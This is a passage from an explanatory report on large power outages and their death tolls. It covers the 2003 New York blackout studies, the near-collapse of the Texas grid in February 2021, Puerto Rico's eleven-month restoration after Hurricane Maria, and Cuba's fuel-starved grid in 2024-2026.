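A 122 percent rise from 12 extra accidental deaths implies an expected total of only about 10 in the city over those two days, so a few deaths more or fewer would change the percentage greatly. The 78 extra deaths from disease compare with an expected total of about 312, so the range of 12 to 41 percent means roughly 37 to 128 additional deaths. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase, but the exact figure of 90 extra deaths is far from certain.

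Anderson and Bell also tested whether the blackout killed only people who would have died within days anyway. If so, deaths should have dropped below the expected level soon afterwards, but the risk of death remained slightly elevated for the rest of August. This is evidence that the blackout did not just bring deaths forward by a few days, though some of the dead may still have had only months to live. The elevated risk could also mean that the model left out something else that raised deaths that August, in which case the estimate of deaths from the blackout may be slightly too high.

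The city's health department attributed only six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide. EBSCO's *Northeastern blackout of 2003* gives eleven for the whole affected region. The city's count is about half of Anderson and Bell's estimate for accidental deaths alone, but it is within their range, which works out to roughly 3 to 28 people. Officials may have counted the accidents fairly accurately. The large gap between the official count and Anderson and Bell's total comes from deaths from disease, which officials can rarely trace to an outage.

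Shao Lin, an epidemiologist at the New York State Department of Health, and her colleagues compared deaths and hospital admissions on 14 and 15 August with those on ordinary summer days and on days that were just as hot. Deaths and respiratory admissions rose more than on the equally hot days, so heat alone does not explain the increase. Admissions for heart and kidney disease did not rise.

The two studies agree that the blackout increased deaths. Anderson and Bell found many additional cardiovascular deaths and very few respiratory ones, while Lin's team found more respiratory admissions but no rise in cardiovascular ones. This may be because people whose breathing equipment failed usually reached a hospital in time, while some people with heart attacks died before they got there. Ambulances were slower that day, and phones did not always work. This explanation is only a plausible guess,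 because the daily numbers are small and neither study followed individual patients.

More recent data support the respiratory finding. *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* covers older Americans and others insured through the public Medicare programme in 2018. Emergency respiratory admissions were 2.5 percent higher on days when a county had an outage of eight hours or more, and 6.7 percent higher when the outage affected at least 5 percent of the county's customers. If outages cause these admissions, wider outages should produce a larger increase, because they reach more of the patients in the data.

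### From one day to several

New York's 90 deaths can't be multiplied by the number of days to estimate deaths in a longer blackout, because some of the dangers were greatest in the first few hours. People were stuck in lifts and dark subway tunnels without knowing what had happened, less than two years after the attacks of September 11, and Lin suggested that the stress could have triggered heart attacks. By the fifth day of a blackout, everyone would be out of the lifts, but other dangers would have grown, such as running out of insulin while the pharmacies are closed. We can't tell from a one-day blackout which effect would be larger.

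New York's experience may be better evidence of how the size of the affected area matters. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that linked smaller outages in the city between 2002 and 2014 to increases in deaths of 2 to 6 percent, far below the 28 percent increase in 2003. When only one neighbourhood loses power, its residents can walk to an open pharmacy or stay with a friend across town, and ambulances do not have to serve a whole city without power. The comparison is rough because the studies counted deaths over different periods.

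*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* covers a longer period. It compared residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 with residents of homes that kept it. The odds of dying within seven days of landfall were 24 percent higher in the homes without power, with a range of 5 to 47 percent. Within 30 days they were 12 percent higher. Because both groups went through the same hurricane, this comparison is a better test of the effect of power loss than a storm's total death toll. The homes that lost power may still have been hit harder in other ways, and nursing home residents are much frailer than most people.

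The Florida hurricane struck in September and the New York blackout in August, so neither can show what happens when people lose their heating in freezing weather.

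## Texas, 2021: a grid minutes from collapse

In February 2021, millions of Texans lost both electricity and heating. Temperatures fell to about -19°C in Dallas and -11°C in Houston. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid for most of the state, deliberately cut off so many homes that some had no power for four days. These cuts, known as load shedding, kept the grid from collapsing, so the harm came from the cuts, ice damage to local lines and the cold.

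### The night of 15 February

At about 8 p.m. on Sunday 14 February, electricity demand in Texas reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets grid standards (NERC), found that power plants kept up with demand for about two more hours. Then roughly 6,000 megawatts of generation failed in three hours, more than half of it because equipment froze.

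ERCOT first called on customers who had agreed in advance to use less power in an emergency. That was not enough, and at 01:20 it ordered local utilities to start cutting power to customers.

| Time | Total cuts ordered | Frequency | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | 1,000 MW | 59.94 Hz | First cuts |
| 01:26 | 1,000 MW | 60.00 Hz | Frequency briefly returns to normal |
| 01:45 | 2,000 MW | 59.82 Hz | Five generators fail between 01:44 and 01:49 |
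| 01:51 | 5,000 MW | below 59.4 Hz | Nine-minute timers start at many power plants |
| 01:54 | 5,000 MW | 59.304 Hz | Lowest point |
| 01:55 | 8,500 MW | above 59.4 Hz | Timers stop |
| 02:02 | 10,500 MW | above 60 Hz | Cuts outweigh further plant failures |

By then even small failures moved the frequency a long way. At 01:18 a single generator producing 133 megawatts disconnected, and frequency fell by 0.031 hertz. With 5 percent droop and about 64,000 megawatts running, the fall should have been much smaller:

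0.05 × 60 × (133 ÷ 64,000) = 0.006 hertz

The actual fall was five times as large because most plants had no spare output left, so their governors could not respond. Low or fast-changing frequency also disabled some plants directly. Coal and gas plants lost nearly 4,000 megawatts this way, including a 933-megawatt coal unit whose boiler controls could not adjust.

About 17,000 megawatts of generation had protective relays that would disconnect it after nine minutes below 59.4 hertz. Automatic load shedding in Texas starts at 59.3 hertz. The frequency stayed between those two levels for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, leaving 4 minutes and 37 seconds before the relays would have acted. Automatic shedding cut only about 276 megawatts, at the frequency's lowest point, so the grid's survival depended on operators ordering cuts manually and local companies carrying them out quickly.

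At the nine-minute limit, Texas would have lost more than a quarter of the generation it still had. Frequency would have fallen below 59.3 hertz, triggering automatic load shedding. Local companies had to make at least 25 percent of demand available for these cuts, or roughly 15,000 megawatts that night. Even if every relay had worked, the cuts might not have covered the loss. FERC and NERC concluded that such abrupt cuts could also have pushed voltage or frequency too high and disconnected more plants, and that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

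Bill Magness, then ERCOT's chief executive, also told Congress that it was "not clear" the automatic cuts would have prevented further collapse (*Response to Post-Hearing Questions*, 2021). He had earlier warned ERCOT's board that staying below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes risked damaging generators and slowing restoration, according to S&P Global (2021). A total blackout was a serious danger at that point, though nobody has shown that it was certain.

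### Frozen plants and missing gas

ERCOT kept ordering cuts for nearly three days, up to 20,000 megawatts at the worst point. From the morning of 15 February to the early afternoon of 17 February, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, equal to 49 percent of the winter record set on Sunday evening. Magness gives a higher figure of 52,037 megawatts for the morning of 16 February, but it counts wind and solar plants at their maximum rated output, which they would not have reached in that weather.

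Every major type of power plant had failures. FERC (2021) found that 58 percent of the generating units that failed across Texas and neighbouring areas were gas-fired and 27 percent were wind. Freezing caused 44.2 percent of the failures and fuel problems 31.4 percent. Argonne National Laboratory's *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (2021) reports that over half of the state's wind capacity was already out of service when the emergency began, and that one plant took until 18 February to return to full power because a faulty pressure-sensing line had sent a false signal.

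FERC estimates that protecting four types of component from ice and cold could have reduced outages in ERCOT's area by 67 percent. Most of the generating units that froze across the region did so at temperatures they were supposed to withstand. Federal investigators had recommended better winter preparation after a similar freeze in 2011, but 26 units in ERCOT's area still had no winter plan.

The gas supply was failing too. Wells and processing equipment froze, and some companies shut wells early to protect them. On 17 February, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half its January average. Many power plants had bought gas or pipeline space on terms that gave other customers priority, so they were among the first to run short.

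Gas companies in Texas depend on the electric grid to produce and process most of their gas. ERCOT decided how many megawatts to cut, but local utilities chose which lines to switch off and tried to spare those serving customers registered as critical, such as hospitals. Most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed had never registered, and some lost power. That reduced the gas supply, so gas-fired plants produced less electricity and ERCOT had to cut off more customers. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumps.

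This loop probably made the crisis worse without being its main cause. Power losses caused 21.5 percent of the fall in gas production, and gas supply problems caused 27.3 percent of power plant failures. If each unit of lost gas contributed equally to those failures, power losses at gas sites would explain roughly 6 percent of them (0.215 × 0.273). Deliberate power cuts would explain only part of that, because ice and wind also brought down lines that fed gas sites. The loop would be far more dangerous after a full collapse, when every gas site without its own generator would lose power.

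Texas could also import very little power, because its only links to other grids are direct-current connections that can carry about 1,220 megawatts. The neighbouring Southwest Power Pool had an average of 20,000 megawatts of generating capacity unavailable, or 46 percent of its record winter demand, a share close to Texas's. But it imported as much as 6,457 megawatts from areas farther east with milder weather, and its operators cut off at most 2,718 megawatts of demand, for just over four hours in total. The Southwest Power Pool may also have had more spare plants, but the imports probably account for much of the difference between its outages and those in Texas.

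### Why rolling cuts lasted for days

Officials had told Texans to expect short, rotating power cuts, but a University of Houston survey found that almost 70 percent of people on the ERCOT grid lost power, for an average of 42 hours (Texas Tribune, 2021). The federal investigation's figure of more than 4.5 million people is much lower than the survey implies, possibly because it counts customer accounts, many of which serve a whole household.

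The cuts were so large that local companies ran out of lines to rotate. At the peak, they had to keep as much as 28 percent of demand switched off. Suppose a company has 100 lines with equal demand, and 40 of them serve hospitals, police stations and other critical customers. It must reserve another 25 for automatic load shedding, which leaves 35 for rotation. Since 28 of those must be off at any moment, each has power only a fifth of the time. If 47 lines serve critical customers, only 28 are left to rotate, and all of them stay off continuously.

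A home on the same line as a hospital could therefore keep its power while a home a few streets away had none for days. Some companies cut lines they had reserved for automatic shedding, which left the grid less protected if frequency fell again. Cold load pickup, the surge in demand when power returns after a long outage, would have made it even harder to rotate the outages.

Other homes stayed without power after the shortage eased. The Texas journalist Erin Douglas reported that ice had damaged local lines and that crews had to reconnect some areas by hand.

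Almost half of the people in the Houston survey also lost their water supply. Authorities told more than 14 million people to boil their water after pipes burst and pumps lost power. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the Texas economy at 80 to 130 billion dollars.

### How many people died

The official death toll rose from 111 in March to 151 in May and 210 in July, and the state's final count was 246. The Texas Department of State Health Services' *February 2021 Winter Storm-Related Deaths* (2021) explains that officials count both direct and indirect deaths from a disaster. They relied on death certificates, reporting forms and informal reports they could verify. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that the state classed 148 of the deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible. Hypothermia caused nearly two-thirds of all the deaths.

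Excess-death estimates are much higher. BuzzFeed News used federal mortality data to estimate that 702 more people than expected died in Texas in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978. Even the bottom of that range is 1.7 times the final official count. Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who advised BuzzFeed News, later estimated 814 excess deaths, a figure he called "very, very preliminary," according to KUT (2022).

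Both estimates had to account for COVID-19, which was already raising deaths in Texas that winter. Karlinsky compared the state's excess deaths with its recorded COVID-19 deaths. The two had risen and fallen together in the weeks before the storm, which suggests that COVID-19 explained nearly all of the earlier excess. During the storm, excess deaths exceeded recorded COVID-19 deaths, and he attributed the difference to the crisis. This method depends on COVID-19 deaths being recorded as well during the storm as before it, even though hospitals and offices were in difficulty.

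The Texas health department objected that this was a statistical exercise, the Austin Monitor reported. But the official count probably missed many deaths from disease, as New York's did in the 2003 blackout. One widow told BuzzFeed News she believed the cold had stopped her husband's heart, although the medical examiner's explanation did not mention the cold.

Neighbouring states had severe cold but no comparable loss of power, and BuzzFeed News found no similar spike in deaths there. This suggests that the outages, and not just the cold, raised deaths in Texas. Karlinsky drew the same conclusion, though his estimate is not fully independent because he had worked on the first one. Homes in colder states may also be better insulated, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, the outages probably caused most of the excess deaths, and a total of several hundred is much more plausible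 than 246.

The BuzzFeed News estimate comes to about 24 deaths per million Texans, compared with about 11 per million New Yorkers in the 2003 blackout. The Texas rate was higher even though almost a third of the people on the state's main grid never lost power. Cold does not explain the whole difference, because the Texas outages also lasted longer for many people.

### The plants meant to restart the grid

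ERCOT had contracts for 28 black-start generators, 13 primary and 15 secondary. All used natural gas as their main fuel. At about 01:45 on 15 February, six minutes before frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, four were out of service and two could produce only part of their normal output, which together removed 14 percent of black-start capacity.

The figures for the whole storm are much worse. FERC and NERC found that 82 percent of the 28 units broke down, failed to start or had to reduce output at some point. Fuel shortages affected 39 percent of them and freezing 18 percent.

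Other published counts are lower. Energy Bulletin, reposting a Wall Street Journal article, gives nine of the 13 primary units and six of the 15 secondary ones. The Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Texans pay millions for units that can restart power grid* gives six of 13 plants. The counts probably differ because some include plants that kept running at reduced output, and some count plants rather than individual units.

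If the grid had collapsed before two o'clock that morning, most of the black-start capacity would have been available at first. But those units would have had to run for days in severe cold, and most of them had trouble over that period. The cold that threatened the grid also threatened the generators and fuel needed to restart it, so a plan that treats breakdowns as independent would badly underestimate the risk of many units failing together.

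A later federal review, FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), describes how ERCOT used computer models to confirm that it had bought enough black-start capacity. In those models, gas kept flowing throughout a blackout. Gas companies told the reviewers that only a limited number of their sites had backup power, so after a real collapse there might be little or no new gas.

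Some black-start units can burn oil stored on site. ERCOT planned to require 72 hours of stored fuel at full output in contracts starting in 2024, although it could grant exemptions. One plant owner told the reviewers that refilling its tanks took 7 to 20 days, so a plant that met the new rule could still be without fuel for days if it ran continuously at full output. Some units also had to start on gas before switching to oil, or needed outside electricity to start on oil, so they might not be able to start in a blackout even with full tanks.

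The reviewers made several voluntary recommendations. They called for a joint restart plan for the gas and electricity industries, more use of stored gas, and tests in which units start on oil alone. They also wanted the state to consider giving black-start plants higher priority for scarce gas. Texas rules adopted in 2022 put homes first, which is reasonable in an ordinary shortage. But after a grid collapse, people might get both gas and power back sooner if black-start plants received fuel first.

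### Would a collapse have lasted weeks?

Three days after the near-collapse, ERCOT officials said a full collapse could have left Texans without power for months, according to The Texas Tribune (2021). Two months later, Magness gave Congress a shorter estimate of "several days to several weeks," but he did not publish a calculation to support it.

Had the Texas grid collapsed, recovery would probably have taken longer than Spain's 18 hours. Texas had no neighbouring grid to help hold its frequency steady, and many of its power plants were unusable. Plants that had survived the cold with electric heaters on their pipes might also have frozen once the heaters lost power. Even after a restart, the grid could have supplied only some customers, because almost half of the needed generation was unavailable.

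Temperatures began to rise on 17 February, and gas production was back to its earlier level by late that month. Frozen plants could thaw, and some could restart with help. One owner later told reviewers that its black-start unit could draw power from a neighbouring grid, start up and then switch back to the Texas grid.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that much of the state would have been without power for several days, and weeks is plausible for some customers. An outage of months would probably have required serious damage to many generators or transformers. Magness warned of damage to generators, but nobody has published evidence that it would have been that widespread. Even an outage of several days would have been far deadlier than the actual blackouts, because almost everyone would have lost power at once in freezing weather.

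### New winter rules

Before 2021, ERCOT visited power plants and shared advice on winter preparation. Texas has since made preparation compulsory. Under the rules described in the 2023 review, ERCOT must inspect every plant at least once every three years, and owners must confirm each autumn that they have finished preparing for winter. Critical gas sites must also prepare for the cold. The state has mapped important gas and electricity equipment, and gas companies now register the sites that should stay powered during power cuts.

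Registering too many customers for protection can leave operators with too few lines for rotating outages. One transmission company's list of priority customers grew from about 200 to more than 2,000 after the storm. Without a ranking, such a list does little to help operators decide whom to reconnect first.

The grid held during a freeze in February 2022. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported many local outages from ice and fallen trees but no widespread blackouts. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the grid could withstand another storm like the one in 2021, which was much more severe. The grid had also held in 2018, when cold comparable to the 2011 freeze disabled only 1,523 megawatts of generation, against 29,729 in 2011. ERCOT credited better winter preparation, but a harsher storm in 2021 still brought the grid close to collapse.

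Federal concern about restarting grids in freezing weather now extends beyond Texas. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) covers the other large American grids and includes the Texas recommendations in an appendix.

Demand in Texas is also rising quickly. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*, from the state's regional reliability body, lists 15.9 gigawatts of new demand with approved planning studies, much of it from data centres. Another 51 gigawatts of projects under review could connect by the end of 2028. Data centres use power day and night, so they would add to demand before dawn in winter, when solar panels produce nothing. Even if winter preparation makes each plant more reliable, Texas will need many more plants to get through another night like 15 February.

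## Puerto Rico, 2017-2018: months without power on a destroyed network

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, a U.S. territory of 3.3 million people in the Caribbean, on 20 September 2017. It destroyed much of the network that carries the power, whereas most of the Texas power plants that froze in 2021 could run again once they thawed. The last customers in Puerto Rico got electricity back in August 2018, after the longest blackout in U.S. history.

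### What the hurricane broke

Hurricane Irma had cut off power to about two-thirds of customers earlier that month, and the island was still recovering when Maria cut off all 1.57 million, according to EIA's *Puerto Rico's electricity service is slow to return after Hurricane Maria* (2017). The Congressional Research Service (2017) described wooden poles knocked down and steel transmission towers stripped of their lines. The island's largest power plants are in the south and supply the big cities in the north, so they could send little power there until crews repaired the lines.

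Before either storm, the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), a publicly owned monopoly, was about $9 billion in debt and had stopped clearing trees from around its lines because it could not afford to. Officials from the federal disaster agency FEMA said this contributed to the destruction, according to *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), a report by the U.S. government's audit office, GAO.

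### Eleven months of reconnection

Until January 2018, PREPA could not count how many customers had power, and officials mostly reported the island's electricity use as a share of its normal peak.

| Date | Time since Maria | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2017 | two weeks | 5.4% of customers |
| 20 October | one month | 18.5% of normal peak load |
| 20 December | three months | 65.4% of normal peak load |
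| 3 January 2018 | three and a half months | 58.1% of customers |
| 10 February | under five months | 75.3% of customers |
| 20 March | six months | 93.4% of customers |
| 18 May | eight months | 98.9% of customers |
| 15 August | nearly eleven months | 100% of customers able to receive power |

The one-month figure comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hurricanes Maria & Irma October 20 Event Summary (Report #69)* (2017), which also assumes that 18.5 percent of customers had power. The share of households with power was probably lower. Greentech Media's *Puerto Rico's Electricity Sales Have Rebounded* reports that homes bought only 3 percent as much electricity that October as a year earlier, while businesses bought about a third as much. Unread meters may have exaggerated the drop, but crews were also prioritizing hospitals, water plants and some industries.

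The gap between load and customers with power was still wide in January, when the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hurricanes Maria & Irma* (2018) reported that load was at 69.4 percent of normal and 57 percent of customers had power. If the ratio of customers with power to load was the same in December, about 54 percent of customers had power after three months. *'Largest blackout in American history' ensues in Maria's aftermath* (Schmidt, 2017) reported that the governor had set a target of 95 percent by 15 December. PREPA reached that level on 29 March.

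*Nearly 1 year after Hurricane Maria, 100 percent of customers have power* (Hoyos, 2018) reports that the last customers reconnected were two families in the mountains of Ponce, but PREPA's final figure of 100 percent excluded homes too damaged to receive electricity. PREPA's figures also seem to count customers who had been reconnected, whether or not their power was on. On 18 April 2018 the failure of one major line cut off almost every customer, PBS reported, yet PREPA's figure for that day was 97.2 percent, the same as the day before.

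### Too few crews, too late

Through the winter, the pace of reconnection depended heavily on how many lineworkers were on the island. The table combines PREPA's weekly lineworker counts with its daily customer figures, both published by GAO. One percentage point is about 15,000 customers.

| Four weeks from | Average number of lineworkers | Rise in customers with power | Rise per 1,000 lineworkers |
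|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 4,000 | 11.9 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 February | 5,600 | 17.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 2 March | 3,400 | 6.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 30 March | 2,100 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |

In January and February, each lineworker reconnected about 45 customers every four weeks, and this rate held steady as the workforce grew by 40 percent. More crews in the autumn would therefore probably have shortened the blackout, provided they had poles and wire. By April the rate had fallen to about 20 customers, most likely because the remaining homes were remote and each repair served fewer people.

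The workforce grew from about 1,800 in early November to a peak of about 5,950 in early February, more than four months after the hurricane. American utilities normally lend each other crews after a storm, but PREPA did not formally ask for them until 31 October. The utility that receives such help usually pays for it, so PREPA's lack of cash may partly explain the delay. PREPA had hired a contractor in September, but that contract ended in November.

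FEMA asked the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers to lead federal repairs to the grid. The Corps had never led a large power restoration after a domestic disaster and had no contract in place for one. It signed its first two contracts in mid-October, but a rival bidder's legal challenge then delayed its attempt to bring in more lineworkers.

Materials were also short. An early order by the Corps included more than 50,000 poles and 6,500 miles of cable, according to FEMA. Puerto Rico had almost nothing in stock, and utilities in Texas and Florida were buying the same supplies after their own hurricanes. Some of the island's equipment was not standard on the mainland, so manufacturers had to make it to order. Army lineworkers had to learn to set concrete poles, which they rarely used at home, according to Eurasia Review's *Army Engineers Restore Majority Of Puerto Rico Power Grid*.

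Everything had to come by sea or air. The port of San Juan, the capital, reopened for daylight operations after three days, so its closure explains little of the eleven-month delay in restoring power. Reaching the damage was harder. Two months after the storm, the Congressional Research Service's *Repair or Rebuild* predicted that damaged rural roads and bridges would be the greatest challenge for repair crews.

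The same two hurricanes damaged more than 90 percent of the overhead lines in the nearby U.S. Virgin Islands, whose utility was also insolvent. But the Virgin Islands had restored power to 90 percent of customers by 25 December, ten weeks before Puerto Rico did. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hurricanes Maria & Irma December 20 Event Summary (Report #83)* (2017) lists 786 outside workers there, or roughly 15 for every thousand customers. Puerto Rico had about 2.5 field workers per thousand. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, and the Virgin Islands had far fewer miles of line to repair. Still, being an island with an insolvent utility cannot explain all of Puerto Rico's delay.

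### Live substations and dark streets

After three months, 83 percent of Puerto Rico's substations were working, but only about half of customers had power. In Spain in 2025, by contrast, operators had restored nearly all demand within three hours of energizing the last transmission substation. In Puerto Rico, miles of line between a working substation and a house could be broken, and operators could not fix that from a control room. Even when the line in the street was live, a house could stay without power if the storm had torn off the fitting where the wire enters the building. The Department of Energy expected a significant number of these fittings to need repair or replacement.

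In April 2025, Puerto Rico's entire grid collapsed, but its lines were still standing and the outage lasted almost two days. Rebuilding the network after Maria took more than 160 times as long.

### How many people died

Puerto Rico's government at first counted 64 deaths. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* explains that many doctors did not know how to record a hurricane's role on a death certificate, so the count missed most people who died for lack of treatment or medicine.

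Researchers at George Washington University, working for the Puerto Rican government, later estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, with a 95 percent range of 2,658 to 3,290. They used registered deaths and allowed for the many people who had left the island.

For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore, Marqués and their colleagues asked 3,299 randomly chosen households who had died, and compared the death rate after the storm with the official rate for the same months of 2016. They estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of December 2017, with a range of 793 to 8,498.

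That range is so wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the hurricane, as the Harvard FXB Center (2018) explains. A count of 38 can easily vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √38, or 6. The 95 percent range is therefore about 12 deaths either way, or 32 percent. Applied to the annual death rate the survey found, this gives:

Death rate after the storm = 14.3 per 1,000, range about 9.7 to 18.9

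Excess over the 2016 rate of 8.8 = 5.5 per 1,000, range about 0.9 to 10.1

Subtracting the normal death rate leaves a much smaller number with the same absolute uncertainty, so a 32 percent error in the death rate becomes an error of more than 80 percent in the excess death rate. The survey also could not count people who lived alone and died. Adjusting for household size raised the estimate to 5,740, with a range of 1,506 to 9,889, according to Weather Underground.

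The two results are consistent, since 2,975 is well inside the survey's range. The lower figure is the better estimate of the total because it uses thousands of death records, though its population adjustment is a weakness. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, found 1,650 more registered deaths in the six months or so after Maria than a year earlier. But fewer people were living on the island, so fewer deaths would have been normal. Adjusting for this with the population figures behind their death rates raises the excess to about 2,200, and a larger allowance for people who left temporarily would raise it further. Cowan and colleagues cite a review of all the estimates that put the likely total at 3,000 to 3,500.

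News reports still often cite the survey's midpoint without its range. In 2026, NOTUS's *Puerto Rico Is Still Waiting on Billions in Aid* reported that Maria killed "as many as 4,645 people", which presents the middle of a very wide range as an upper limit.

Neither study can isolate the effect of losing power, because the whole island lost it at once and no similar group kept its electricity. Survey respondents blamed a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care, but a patient might miss dialysis because the clinic had no power or because a bridge was out.

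Some evidence suggests that the outage contributed substantially to the deaths. Kishore and Marqués found that the death rate was still high at the end of December, long after the wind and floods had passed. In Cowan and colleagues' data, death rates rose by 43 percent for sepsis, 18 percent for cardiovascular disease and 15 percent for diabetes, but did not rise for cancer. The number of registered accidental deaths rose by only 62. These deaths seem to reflect a long breakdown in daily care more than storm injuries, and the lack of electricity was one major cause of that breakdown.

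The estimated 2,975 deaths amount to about 900 per million people, compared with about 24 per million in the Texas blackouts. Nobody knows how much of that difference is due to the longer outage and how much to the hurricane's other damage.

### Living without power

McLaughlin (2017) reported in *After Hurricane Maria, 95 percent of Puerto Rico still without power* that only 12.1 percent of people had mobile phone service two weeks after the storm. The average household in the survey went 41 days without mobile service, 68 without water and 84 without electricity, according to PreventionWeb's *Study estimates a prolonged increase in death rate in Puerto Rico*. The study period ended 102 days after the hurricane, when many people still had no power. PREPA's figures for 2018 add about 20 days per customer, so the average time without electricity was probably a little over 100 days.

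Generators kept essential services going. Three days after Maria, FEMA had only 31 generators on the island and 695 in its entire stock, Schwartz reported for PBS. The Army Corps of Engineers eventually installed more than 2,300 at hospitals and other critical sites; its previous record was 310, after Hurricane Katrina. More than 700 were still running in May 2018.

Generators needed regular refuelling, and in the first weeks people queued for hours to buy fuel. By 20 October, 873 of the island's 1,110 filling stations were open and the Department of Energy considered fuel stocks adequate. The fuel supply recovered much faster than the grid, which let households and businesses with generators get by for months.

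Jazmín Méndez, whose mountaintop home in Ponce was among the last to be reconnected, spent most of a year without a working fridge or lights. The Press Democrat's *Nearly a year after Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rico finishes restoring power* describes her living room full of beach coolers, water jugs and gas cans. She said she fell into a depression at first and then got used to the situation. Some communities started repairs themselves. A photograph published with Nestel (2018) shows municipal workers in Coamo putting up a power pole for one resident's home four months after the storm.

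Many people left the island. The population estimates behind Cowan and colleagues' rates imply a fall of about 200,000 people between 2016 and 2018, though the population was already shrinking before the hurricane. As U.S. citizens, Puerto Ricans could move to the mainland without a visa. Someone who needed dialysis or an electric breathing machine could have power again within a day by flying to Florida. Migration probably saved lives, and it reduced the number of people the island had to supply.

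### How much depended on the mainland

Of the roughly 5,950 lineworkers on the island at the peak, only 920 worked for PREPA. At the pace of January and February, those 920 alone would have needed almost three years to reconnect everyone. The true figure might be closer to two years, because early repairs to main lines had reconnected many customers at once. Either timeline would also have depended on poles, cable and fuel continuing to arrive from elsewhere.

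The money to restore service also came from outside. PREPA could not pay its debts, and GAO reported in October 2019 that federal agencies had provided about $3.9 billion. Puerto Rico's experience is therefore good evidence that most people can survive months without grid power if a rich country with a working grid sends fuel, generators and crews and takes in those who leave. It is much weaker evidence about a blackout across that entire country, because storms in Texas and Florida alone were enough to make poles and wire scarce.

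### The grid in 2026

Much of the work after Maria was temporary or partial, and permanent rebuilding has been slow. GAO's *Puerto Rico Grid Recovery* (2026) found that federal agencies had committed about $14 billion since 2017 but had not paid out about 75 percent of it. Only nine of 258 large FEMA-funded projects were complete in December 2025. Overgrown vegetation causes about half of the island's outages, yet by February 2026 crews had used federal money to clear about 400 of a planned 16,000 miles of line.

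Puerto Ricans lose power more often than people in any U.S. state, and rolling blackouts continue, according to GAO's *El Apagón* (2026). The island has so little spare generation that shutting down a plant to repair it can cause power cuts. Parts for the old plants can take up to two years to arrive, and new substation transformers can take longer.

Rooftop solar panels with batteries offer households some protection, because the panels can recharge the batteries every day without a fuel delivery. LUMA Energy, the private company that has run the island's power lines since 2021, also pools home batteries to support the grid. By February 2026 Puerto Rico's housing department had spent $499 million of about $1.8 billion in federal money committed to residential and community solar and related projects.

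But in 2025 the Department of Energy moved $365 million to grid repairs from solar and storage for places such as health centres and public housing, and in January 2026 it cancelled up to $350 million in grants for solar power in vulnerable households. Officials said the grid had more immediate needs. That is reasonable while the island is short of generation, since a repaired plant helps everyone connected to it. After another hurricane like Maria, though, a repaired plant would not help a mountain home whose line was down. Solar panels and a battery could run that home's fridge and lights for months if the panels survived the wind.

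## Cuba, 2024-2026: a grid without enough fuel

Cuba has not had enough electricity for its 9.4 million people since at least 2024. Its power plants are old and short of fuel, though most of its power lines are standing, unlike Puerto Rico's after Hurricane Maria. Operators switch off much of the country for most of the day, and the entire grid has collapsed at least 13 times since October 2024. Operators have restarted it each time, usually within a day or two, and then resumed the same daily cuts.

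### Old plants, then an oil blockade

Cuba has 16 large thermal generating units, in plants mostly built in the 1960s and 1970s. Infobae's *El incendio en una central termoeléctrica de Cuba* (2026), which draws on the Spanish news agency EFE, reports that nine of the 16 were out of service on 16 October 2026. One had caught fire that morning, and the others had broken down or were under maintenance. The state utility, Unión Eléctrica (UNE), expected to have 740 megawatts available that evening to meet a demand of 2,900 megawatts. It planned to cut off 75.5 percent of demand, the highest share since it began publishing these figures in 2022.

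Some of the damage dates from July 2022, when a boiler fire disabled the second unit at Felton, a plant in the east. OnCubaNews reported that its loss left the grid without even a minimum reserve. UNE still listed the unit as broken in December 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026). The largest plant, Antonio Guiteras, had disconnected more than 24 times in 2026 by late October, according to 14ymedio's *Nueva desconexión parcial del sistema eléctrico nacional*. It needs a full overhaul, which would take it offline, and the grid can barely manage a day without it.

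The thermal plants burn mostly Cuba's own heavy crude. Hundreds of smaller diesel and fuel-oil engines around the country depend much more on imports, which were already unreliable before 2026. In January 2026 the United States intervened in Venezuela, a major supplier of Cuba's oil, and then threatened tariffs on any country that sent oil to the island. Mexico suspended its shipments. *Cuba Hit With Another Blackout* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ETV Bharat, describes the US aim as forcing a change in Cuba's political system.

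By 18 September Cuba had received only one major shipment of crude since the restrictions began, about 100,000 tonnes from Russia, according to Xinhua's *Cuba suffers another nationwide blackout* (2026). A tonne of crude contains roughly 11.6 megawatt-hours of heat, and an old plant turns about a third of that into electricity:

100,000 × 11.6 × 0.33 ≈ 380,000 megawatt-hours

Cuba would use about 60,000 megawatt-hours a day if everyone had power, so the whole cargo could fully supply the country for little more than six days.

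The blockade is not complete. The Rio Times cites U.S. government data showing that the United States exported 343,000 barrels of fuel to Cuba in September, though the data do not show whether any of it reached a power plant. In May the energy minister, Vicente de la O Levy, said Cuba had "absolutely no fuel, no diesel" for generation. Some plants were still running on domestic crude and gas, so he was exaggerating if he meant the whole grid, but the statement may have been close to true for the diesel engines.

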